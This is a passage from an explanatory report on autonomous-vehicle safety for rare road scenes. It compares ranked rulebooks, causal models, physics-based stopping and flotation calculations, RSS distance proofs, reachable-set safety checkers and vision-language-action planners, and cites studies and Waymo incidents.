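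Other researchers have made ranked rules practical for planning. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) relax the lowest-ranked rules first when no path can satisfy every rule. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2023) convert a ranking into a single reward that standard optimisation methods can handle. For example, if four rules are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, obeying the top rule earns more than obeying the other three together (8 against 7), so the path with the most points is the one strict ranking would prefer.

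### What an inspector could check

The strongest argument for ranked rules is that people can read them. A regulator with a list of Waymo's priorities in August 2025 could have asked, before any car acted on them, why avoiding an obstruction ranked above obeying a stop arm. An end-to-end model contains no such list, though engineers can still run its planned paths through a separate rule checker. Readable rules give premise 4 some support, because a developer can show before deployment that the priorities are right. The developer would still have to show that the car recognises when each rule applies, which the car failed to do on January 12.

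NHTSA has asked for something close to such a list. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo to state the criteria by which the software or remote staff may decide to pass a stopped school bus, and whether they vary by location. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, which is needed to calculate a rate of violations.

The criteria for stopping have to vary. In the January 12 violation, the Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus on an undivided five-lane road, and Texas law required it to stop. Washington State exempts oncoming drivers on roads with three or more lanes, so the car could lawfully have driven on there. Koopman adds that a crossing guard's raised stop paddle means stop, but a paddle hanging at the guard's side does not, and neither does a stop sign printed on a child's T-shirt.

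Each exception adds a condition that the car can misjudge, and a mistake does more harm when the rule ranks higher. To follow the officers out of the Woodside fire, a car would have to rank a police order above the ban on driving against traffic. With that ranking, anyone the software mistook for an officer could send the car the wrong way up a freeway ramp.

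## Causal models of a road scene

A rulebook ranks a car's options once its software has worked out what is happening. A causal model is meant to help the software work that out by representing how a scene came about. For example, it might represent that cones stand beside a lane because a crew is working in it, and that other drivers keep out because of the cones. If premise 3 is right, a car with such a model should cope with a cone layout that appears in no recording.

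### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The variables are the features of a situation that can take different values, and each equation gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame level equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if not.

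A model of a car's brakes could start with two equations:

light = pedal

slowing = pedal × grip

The pedal is 1 if the driver presses it and 0 otherwise, and grip is the deceleration that the road allows. Anyone who sees that the light is on can conclude that the car is slowing. But suppose a mechanic wires the light to stay on. Setting the light this way replaces the first equation in the model with light = 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The pedal is still at 0, so the car does not slow. Observing the light and setting it therefore support different conclusions, even though the light and the slowing are perfectly correlated in ordinary driving on a given surface.

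In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels and writes "do(x)" for setting a variable to x.

| Level | Symbol | Driving question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y∣x) | The brake lights ahead are on. Is that car slowing? |
| Intervention | P(y∣do(x)) | If this car brakes now, will the van behind hit it? |
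| Counterfactual | P(yₓ∣x′, y′) | This car braked late and hit a van. Would it have stopped if it had braked sooner? |

Pearl argues that observations alone, however numerous, cannot answer questions about interventions. Suppose 10% of trips meet ice. On ice, 90% of drivers slow down, and 5% of them skid, compared with 20% of those who don't slow down. On dry roads, only 10% of drivers slow down, and 0.5% of them skid, compared with 1% of those who don't. Slowing down reduces skidding on both surfaces, but in the combined records 2.75% of slow drivers skid and only 1.2% of fast ones, because half the slow drivers are on ice.

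If a model includes ice as a cause of both slowing and skidding, it can correct for this:

P(skid∣do(slow)) = Σ P(skid∣slow, z) × P(z)

Here z is the road surface, and the sum weights each surface by how common it is overall. The skid rate would be 0.95% if everyone drove slowly and 2.9% if nobody did. The correction works only because someone identified ice as a common cause and recorded it.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists three steps for a counterfactual: abduction, intervention and prediction. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second braked 40 metres before a stopped van and hit it at 10 metres per second. Abduction infers the hidden condition of the road from this result: it allowed a deceleration of (20² − 10²)/(2 × 40) = 3.75 metres per second squared. The intervention starts the braking half a second, or 10 metres,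 earlier. The prediction is that the car would still have hit the van, but at 5 metres per second.

### The brake light on the dashboard

Imitation learning works at the level of association, and more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts continued braking very well, so the first network learns to brake when it is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. Mistaking something that accompanies an action for its cause is called causal confusion.

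The dashboard example is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated car climbing a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some networks also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. When the networks took control, those without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

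De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove 46% less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The difference in distance is the more reliable result because the collision counts varied widely.

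Causal confusion is hard to detect in tests that compare planned paths with recordings, because the misleading correlation also holds in the test recordings. Waymo's contest on rare scenes has this weakness, since the car's earlier decisions don't affect the situations it faces later.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which variables matter. Each of n variables may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train one network that can act according to any of these graphs, let it try some of them, and keep the graph that earns the highest reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this method found the correct causes after tens of attempts. But a car would drive badly while trying out wrong graphs, so these experiments belong in a simulator.

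Later researchers looked for remedies that need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with learners that copy the previous action, but its method can work from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting conditions to identify misleading variables, then mask them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause, but they tested it only on a pole balanced on a cart and a simple robot arm. Driving researchers have mostly used practical measures. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the ChauffeurNet system randomly hides the car's past motion during training, and the RAD system trains in reconstructed scenes with rewards designed to teach the right causes.

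*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause, because the hazard makes the expert brake and the braking turns on the brake light. A learner that cannot detect the hazard has little choice but to rely on the light. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes this kind of shortcut as an open problem for end-to-end driving.

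### A model of a closed lane

A small model shows what causal reasoning could add. A freeway has two lanes in the car's direction, and a crew may be working in either of them. The model has five variables:

- **Road work:** in the left lane, the right lane or neither. The crew decides this, so the model has no equation for it.
- **Cones:** a row between the lanes if there is road work, and none otherwise.
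- **Markings:** worn or ground away if there is road work or the paint is old.
- **Workers:** in the lane with the road work, if the crew is on shift.
- **Other cars' paths:** each driver takes the lane without road work, except for the 10% who make a mistake.

The car comes to a zigzag of cones between the lanes, unlike anything in its training data. The markings are worn, three cars ahead have taken the right lane, and no workers are visible. In this model, the cones mean that there is road work in one of the lanes. The worn markings don't help identify which one, but the other cars do. Each driver is assumed to have a 90% chance of choosing the open lane, independently of the others. If the work is in the left lane, the chance that all three take the right one is 0.9³, or 72.9%. If it is in the right lane, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Assuming that the two lanes were equally likely to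 be closed to begin with, the probability that the left lane is closed is 0.729/0.730, or 99.9%. The car takes the right lane and allows for unseen workers in the left one.

This calculation doesn't use the shape of the zigzag, so it doesn't matter that the layout is new. The model could also handle cones that a storm has blown onto the shoulder. A learner that has found workers only beside standing cones might treat the lane as clear. In the causal model, the wind determines where the cones are but doesn't affect the road work, so workers may still be in the lane.

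If the three cars ahead are instead robotaxis with the same software, they interpret the cones in the same way and are either all right or all wrong. Together they provide no more evidence than a single driver, so the true probability that the left lane is closed is 90%, but the model still calculates 99.9%. One time in ten, the three cars have entered the closed lane, and the model directs this car to follow them with almost complete confidence.

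This failure is realistic, since three Waymos entered the same closure near Burlingame. An engineer could fix the model by adding shared software as a common cause of the other cars' paths, but would first have to realize that this cause was missing.

### Do mechanisms stay the same?

The general argument for causal models is that a mechanism works the same way however often it operates. The same equations describe brakes and tyres on common and rare roads, and a crew's reason for putting out cones does not depend on how the cones are arranged. Rare scenes differ from common ones in the causes present and how those causes combine. A model that represents mechanisms separately from their frequencies should therefore work in rare scenes too.

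De Haan and colleagues formalize this by treating a shift in the situations a driver meets as an intervention on those situations. A learner that correctly predicts what the expert would do under such interventions is robust to the shift. They prove that, under mild assumptions, only a learner with the correct causal graph can make these predictions. Pearl also holds that a system needs a causal model to be robust to a changed environment.

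Even when its graph is correct, a causal model also needs equations that hold in the new conditions. A model may correctly list water depth as a cause of stalling, but if its equation is based on puddles up to 10 centimetres deep, it may be badly wrong at 60 centimetres. Similarly, learning what causes a human driver to brake doesn't reveal what the driver would do in a flood if no recording includes one.

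The claim that mechanisms are stable is stronger for physics than for human conventions. For example, a police car's flashing lights mean something different during a traffic break. Adding a variable for the traffic break would restore a stable rule, but then the argument works only for a model that already includes the right variables.

#### Choosing the variables

Engineers usually choose the variables by hand, and their choices differ. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, build their graph from a planner's internal representations of objects, the map, other road users and the car itself. *CausalDrive* (2026) separates where a driver intends to go from their driving style, because different mixtures of the two can produce similar paths. Data cannot always settle which choice is right. Pearl gives an example of a model with three variables, each connected to the other two, and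 notes that its assumptions have no testable consequences. The model's answer therefore depends entirely on whether those assumptions are true.

A language model could help draw up the list. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers had Claude write roughly 100 rules and ran them in the driving simulator CARLA. One rule slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it when it cannot observe cross traffic. This method covers more situations with little effort, but examples can be missing from the model's training text just as they can from driving data.

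#### Reading them from images

A camera delivers pixels, and software has to turn them into variables such as "road work in the left lane". De Haan and colleagues tested how much this matters by mathematically mixing the variables in the hill-climbing task, so that each input combined all of them. Their method's score then fell from −137 to −145 when it learned by trying graphs, and from −140 to −165 when it learned by asking the expert.

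*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds causal graphs of scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. It classes an object as active if removing it from the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. An object is dormant if one physically possible change could make it active within half a second, and anything else is a distractor. For a car crossing a junction on a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a parked car may be a distractor.

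Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the graphs, and people checked all 3,189 and corrected 46% of them. About 90% of the corrections changed an object's causal status, most often because the model had treated a distractor as a cause. The model had received labelled boxes around the objects, their positions and speeds, and a map, so poor object detection explains few of these errors. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have been partly responsible.

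#### Causes that nobody listed

A causal model assumes that everything it leaves out keeps its normal value. The equations for the gas grill omit oxygen, so they work only when oxygen is present. The closed-lane model omits the possibility that both lanes are closed. If a sinkhole opened across the whole road and someone put out a few cones, the model would still identify one lane as open.

Software can partly guard against this by checking whether any cause in its model explains what it observes. If every car ahead swerves and the model contains no reason for it, the model is probably missing something. The car can then slow down without knowing what is missing.

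### Systems that researchers have built

Several research groups have built driving software on these ideas. None of their published tests took place on a public road.

The most explicit systems apply logical rules to objects that a neural network has detected. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses 35 driving rules with defaults and exceptions. For instance, a car moves left round an obstacle unless the left lane is occupied. If the camera misreads a 35 mph sign in a city as 85, the rules keep the car to a speed that is reasonable for a city. Each decision comes with a proof that an engineer can read.

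Kothawade and colleagues argue that the system will never make a wrong decision if its rules and inputs are correct. Rare scenes put both conditions in doubt. They tested the rules on real street scenes labelled by hand, so the system did not have to recognise what was in them. They report that it decided correctly in cases where machine learning had failed, but give no error rate. A decision in a city scene took 0.41 seconds on average and up to 0.87 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres.

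*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the same family of logic for abduction, which infers the best explanation for what the camera observes. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such inference to check a car's perception. If a group of cars crosses the junction ahead, the car's own light is probably red, whatever its camera detects. If several cars change lanes at the same spot and no junction explains it, there is probably an obstacle.

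They tested the system in CARLA, partly in bad weather. In eight recordings, the rules raised the accuracy of traffic-light detection from 24–76% to 41–85%. The original network was very poor. In five of the eight recordings, it was wrong more than half the time on a question with only two answers. In a second test with a better network, accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%.

The system scored 100% on stopped vehicles blocking the road, but every frame in that test contained an obstruction and the other cars always changed lanes, so a program that always reported an obstacle would have scored the same. A more informative test used animals absent from the network's training data. The network alone detected none. With the rules, which ran only when the network was uncertain, the system found 29% of the animals in one simulated town and 33% in another, without false alarms. This is direct evidence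 for premise 3, although the system still missed about two thirds of the animals.

Kimbrell and colleagues assume that the group of cars is right, and the closed-lane model relies on the same assumption. Both approaches could give wrong results if a fleet of robotaxis shared a fault, and neither has a group to learn from on an empty road.

Chembu and colleagues used their causal graphs to test existing driving models with 7,285 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels and causal discovery. The best of the 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing. The models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths (the correlation was −0.1). With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but the result does not support the idea that a model that can answer causal questions also uses those answers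 when driving.

CausalVAD instead uses a causal graph during training. Tang and colleagues start from the end-to-end planner VAD-tiny and try to remove misleading correlations with the correction used earlier to separate ice from slow driving. They cannot observe the hidden common causes, so they run a trained planner over its training data, sort its internal representations into 19 clusters, and use these clusters in place of z in the formula.

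On nuScenes recordings, the average error of the planned paths fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the share that led to a collision fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. The error on turns, which are less common than straight driving in the data, fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. In a simulator where each decision affected what the car faced next, it completed 19% of the routes, compared with 14% for VAD-tiny and 49% for the best system in the comparison, which did not use this method.

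Tang and colleagues also tested for the confusion de Haan and colleagues described by giving the planner a false speed. When they set the speed to zero, the error rose to 6.94 metres for VAD-tiny and 4.80 metres for CausalVAD. They interpret the smaller rise as less dependence on the shortcut, but the error grew about ninefold in both models. The models differed more when the speed was set to 100 metres per second, with the error growing 25-fold for VAD-tiny and 11-fold for CausalVAD. Some dependence on speed is appropriate, because a car's speed limits where it can be three seconds later.

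These results suggest that causal training helps with situations that are under-represented in the data. It is less likely to help with situations that are absent, because all 19 clusters come from the training set. If no recording includes a flood, no value of z in the formula represents one.

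## Physical models and calculated safety margins

Software can use a physical model to predict what deep water will do to a car, even with no recordings of floods. The equations for friction and buoyancy hold on roads that no test car has visited, but the software needs the right numbers to use them, and those are often hard to get in rare situations.

### Stopping and floating

On a level road, the distance a car needs to stop with its brakes fully on is

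v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the tyres grip. At 29 metres per second (65 mph), a car on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7 needs 61 metres. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 107 metres. Half a second of reaction time adds 14.5 metres in both cases.

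The equation gives the longer stopping distance directly, whereas a network trained only on dry roads would have no basis for predicting it. Engineers can also solve the equation for speed. If the car can detect obstacles only 61 metres ahead on the wet road, it should drive no faster than 22 metres per second (49 mph), even if it reacts instantly.

A car floats once it displaces its own weight of water. An electric car might have a mass of 2,250 kg, a footprint of 9 square metres and an underside 15 cm above the road. A cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kg, so if the car's body were a watertight box, it would have to sink 2,250 / (1,000 × 9) = 0.25 metres into the water to float. With the 15 cm of clearance added, the car would start to float in water about 40 cm deep. A real car leaks, which delays floating, but its wheels also displace some water, which makes it float sooner.

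Flowing water can move the car before the car floats. At a depth of 35 cm, the water supports 80% of the car's weight, so the tyres have only a fifth of their usual grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, they can resist about 1,770 newtons of sideways force. The force of a current hitting the car side-on is roughly half the water's density times the submerged area times the square of the current's speed. At 2 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog, that force is 1,880 newtons, which is enough to make the car slide.

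In April 2026, a flood swept a Waymo into Salado Creek after the car had detected the water and slowed down. A calculation like this one, using the water's depth and current, could have shown that the car needed to stop.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, used equations of motion to define how a careful driver behaves. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

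d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the car behind | 29 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the car in front | 29 m/s |
| ρ | Time before the car behind starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | The least braking it then applies | 6 m/s² |
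| B | The hardest braking by the car in front | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. In the example, they come to 14.5 + 0.4 + 77.5 − 52.6, or about 40 metres. The two-second rule for human drivers, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* contrasts with the formula, would give 58 metres.

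When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. If b is smaller than B, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing stopping distances is enough to rule out a collision. Each braking episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and the same argument applies to the next one.

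The proof fails if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3. Ignoring reaction time, the formula gives a safe gap of about 19 metres. But after three seconds, when both vehicles would have slowed to 6 metres per second, the car would have gained 22.5 metres on the lorry, so they would collide. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this flaw and added a second formula to cover it. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* extends the correction to cars with other kinds of braking control.

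RSS has similar rules for oncoming traffic, lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other. The car applies the rules to each nearby road user separately and follows the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the calculation fast.

The proof does not determine which values to choose. If B were infinite, every driver would have to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values.

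Ice makes it much harder to choose a following distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast calculated the distance needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, where the front car can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. The rear car needs 41 metres if it can brake at 0.6 g or more, but 695 metres if ice limits it to 0.05 g. Always leaving 695 metres would be impractical on dry roads.

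### Everywhere another road user could be

The following-distance rule covers one worst case, but at a junction a cyclist might turn, stop or speed up. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the cyclist will be between 6 and 14 metres further along the road. Because the cyclist can also steer, the reachable set is an area, which grows with time. A path is safe if, at each moment, the car is outside every road user's reachable set.

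TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) describes software from the Technical University of Munich that looks three to six seconds ahead in this way. To save computing time, it uses simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones. The resulting sets of possible positions are too large, but this is cautious because they include every position a real road user could reach within the traffic rules.

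The method also works for people and vehicles that the sensors cannot detect. The software assumes that a person or vehicle is just inside each hidden area and calculates where they could go. If a stationary car could be beyond the crest of a hill, the autonomous vehicle must be able to stop within the stretch of road it can observe. With 40 metres of clear view, half a second of reaction time and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to 19 metres per second (43 mph).

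*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulated this situation with three planners. The first had no safety check and could not stop for the hidden car. The second had a safety filter that tested its path against possible hidden vehicles. The third slowed down before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used imagined vehicles to set speed limits at blind junctions and tested the method in simulation and with a real vehicle.

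These methods support premise 3, because they can protect people who appear in no recording of that junction. They still need to assume a limit on what a hidden road user might do. If a car had to allow for traffic approaching from behind a building at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore assumes a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, and its guarantee does not cover drivers who exceed it.

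### Vetoing a learned planner

Engineers can combine these calculations with a learned planner by having the planner generate a path and a separate program check it. The check doesn't depend on how the planner works.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) explains how such a system stays safe from one moment to the next. The car starts with an emergency path that the checker has already approved. It accepts a new path only if that path also leaves an approved emergency path for the next step. If the checker rejects every proposal, the car follows the emergency path from the previous step.

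*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applied this to a language model. In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked three actions: accelerate into the right lane, move right at the same speed, or slow down in the current lane. The checker calculated which positions the car could reach under each action without touching another vehicle. The first action failed because the car ahead blocked all such positions after 2.4 seconds. The second also failed, and the third passed. When the researchers added German traffic rules to the check, the third failed as well, and the car made an emergency stop.

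They then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model planner without a formal checker, in three levels of simulated motorway traffic.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | not applicable |
| SanDRA, others' likeliest movements | 73–83% | about 7% |
| The same with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, others' possible movements | 100% | 4–8% |
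| The same with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

A checker that considers only what other drivers will probably do is not enough to prevent collisions. In simulation, a checker that considered everything they could do prevented all collisions with little extra braking. Adding the traffic rules caused much more braking and cut the distance travelled in the lightest traffic from 114 to 86 metres. Much of this braking came at the start, because many runs began with the car already too close to the one in front. The 90 runs per system covered only 30 starting situations, and the simulated drivers followed a standard model, so the runs barely tested the checker's assumptions.

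Checking is also fast. It took 0.033 seconds on average, during which a car at 65 mph travels about a metre. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to make its suggestions, during which the car would travel about 160 metres, and a small model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) gave their checker a harder test on recorded city traffic. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Inverse, the car followed only safe paths even when the planner ignored all other road users.

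*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) provides the best evidence on rare situations. It added a checker to end-to-end models and tested them on long-tail scenes. The success rate rose by 15% and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53%. The checker could stop for objects that the network did not recognise, because radar detects an obstacle without classifying it. But more runs timed out. When a model steered into the oncoming lane, the checker could stop the car but not find a better path.

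A checker can also interfere with good decisions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied drones with unreliable satellite positioning. Overriding the learned controller's actions did not measurably improve safety, because it cut short avoidance manoeuvres that take several steps. Giving the controller worst-case positions instead, and letting it choose its own response, reduced near-collisions by 90%.

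*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) found that cars also benefit when the safety layer and the learned system exchange information. The safety layer made fewer emergency stops when it could use the learned system's lane information to ignore obstacles outside the car's lane. In another test, the safety layer warned the planner about obstacles that the learned system had missed, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. It completed none in a simulator where the planner responded too late or not at all.

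Mobileye has used a design that combines machine learning with RSS on real vehicles. In the 2017 proposal, machine learning helps the driving policy estimate which action will work out best, and RSS limits the commands the policy may issue. Koopman, Osyk and Weast reported in 2019 that Mobileye and its owner, Intel, were running RSS in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles. Intel funded the study, which gives no collision or braking figures for the fleet.

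### What the proofs guarantee

SanDRA's strongest version guarantees that the car will not collide with anyone if three conditions hold. The car must have accurate positions for other road users, they must keep to the assumed traffic rules and limits on movement, and the car's brakes and tyres must perform as the model predicts.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from driving into it. Even this guarantee depends on what counts as causing a collision. For example, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. A following car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. RSS lets it follow more closely than that, on the assumption that the driver ahead is also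 keeping a safe distance. If the following car then hits the stationary vehicle, it is not considered responsible under RSS.

These guarantees support premise 4 within their limits, because a developer can prove them before any car reaches the road. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues that the limits are wide. It works through how the rules would apply to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles in the United States. That figure comes from human drivers' crashes in 2004. It does not show how often the sensors would supply accurate measurements, and it excludes failures that don't cause a crash, such as entering a closed lane.

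#### A closed lane with nothing in it

A lane that a crew has closed but not yet started work in contains no vehicles, and at freeway speed the gaps of up to 40 metres between cones leave ample room to enter. A checker that tests only for collisions would therefore approve a path through it. None of the 11 Waymo entries in autumn 2026 caused a collision, so all of them would have satisfied a no-collision guarantee.

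Reachable sets would help a little, because the car would slow down for workers who might be hidden behind a parked truck. Engineers could also add a rule against entering closed lanes, as Lin and colleagues added rules from German traffic law. The checker could apply that rule only if the lane were correctly identified as closed, and Waymo's software appears to have got that wrong.

#### Ice that the sensors miss

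Suppose the car in the following-distance example keeps its 40-metre gap on a road that looks dry. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the rear car is on ice that allows only 1. It hits the front car about three seconds later, while travelling roughly 24 metres per second (53 mph) faster. The collision happens because the correct formula was used with the wrong value of b.

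The software cannot safely assume low friction for both cars. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) shows that underestimating the front car's grip is dangerous, because it makes that car's stopping distance look too long. For the autonomous car's own tyres, overestimating grip is the danger. To be cautious, the software must therefore assume that the front car is on a good surface and its own car is on a bad one, which produces the 695-metre gap.

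Koopman, Osyk and Weast propose dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, such as dry level roads or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The software would switch between them as the evidence changes. If the air were near freezing and it had rained recently, the software would assume there were patches of ice even if it had detected none, and it would slow down before a bridge because bridges freeze first. This approach makes good use of causal knowledge and allows a shorter distance when ice is unlikely. However, each proof holds only if the software has chosen the right set of conditions, and that choice is still probabilistic.

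#### Water of unknown depth

The flotation calculation gives a depth limit of about 40 cm, but a camera detects only the water's surface. A detailed map with accurate heights could sometimes supply the depth. Still water is level, so if the map shows the road dipping 80 cm below the point where the water begins, the water is about 80 cm deep at the bottom of the dip. This method would fail if the water were flowing fast or had washed the road away.

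Without an estimate of depth, the cautious choice is to treat all standing water as too deep, which would make blocked streets more common in storms. The proofs also depend on the car reaching a state that stays safe indefinitely, and a car stopped in rising water is not in such a state. *AutoAgent0* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its design. Its recovery paths must pass a safety check, but if none passes, the car brakes without the same assurance.

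### Can anyone define correct driving?

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, argue that nobody can fully specify correct driving in advance. In their example, an out-of-control truck approaches a car from behind at a red light, and the car escapes by running the light. Nobody is hurt, but whether running the light was correct depends on how much it endangered other people and on whether the specification happens to forbid it. They conclude that exceptions define correctness, and that people will disagree about many of them.

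In this example, RSS implies that the car should run the light if the junction is clear, because one of its rules requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying traffic lights gives the same result. The example becomes much harder if a pedestrian is crossing. Under either system, someone then has to decide how much risk to the pedestrian is acceptable to save the car's passengers, and people could reasonably dispute that judgement.

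A more general reply is that a checker does not need a complete definition of correct driving. A rule that prevents rear-end collisions saves lives even if it doesn't cover closed lanes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* makes this argument and proposes judging a driving system by the conditions that its commands provably satisfy. The argument is a convincing defence of checkers, but accepting it means conceding O'Kelly and colleagues' point about complete proofs of safety. A developer can prove that a car meets every listed condition, but safety in a rare situation may depend on a condition that nobody listed.

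Liu and Feng add that even the assumptions behind a partial guarantee are hard to write and verify, because driving involves many variables and the right assumptions may change from scene to scene. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of an accident in simulation. The two approaches can work together, since a proof applies only when its assumptions hold and measurement is needed to find out how often they do.

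## Driving models that explain themselves in words

Unlike a program that checks only for collisions, a vision-language-action model may be able to interpret a row of cones, because its language model has already learned from text and pictures that cover far more than driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tree that has fallen across the car's lane. A model trained without recordings of fallen trees might still infer that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows a lane change.

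Many of these models produce a short written reason before the path. If the reason guided the path, the model would come close to the driver in premise 3, and engineers could read why a car was about to brake. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that the text may only look like reasoning while a separate part of the system chooses the path.

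Three claims about these models are easy to confuse: that training on explanations improves driving, that the explanation controls the path, and that the explanation is correct. Training on explanations could improve a model's driving even if the text it generates on the road has no effect on its path.

### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. The model receives the last two seconds of images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the car's recent motion. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model, Cosmos-Reason, then generates a reason of about 40 tokens. NVIDIA had already trained it on 3.7 million questions about images and videos to give it some physical common sense.

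A separate network, the path decoder, plans roughly the next six seconds. For each tenth of a second it outputs an acceleration and a curvature, and equations of motion convert these into positions that a car can reach.

The decoder learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a human driver's recorded values, a, with random noise, ε:

aₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

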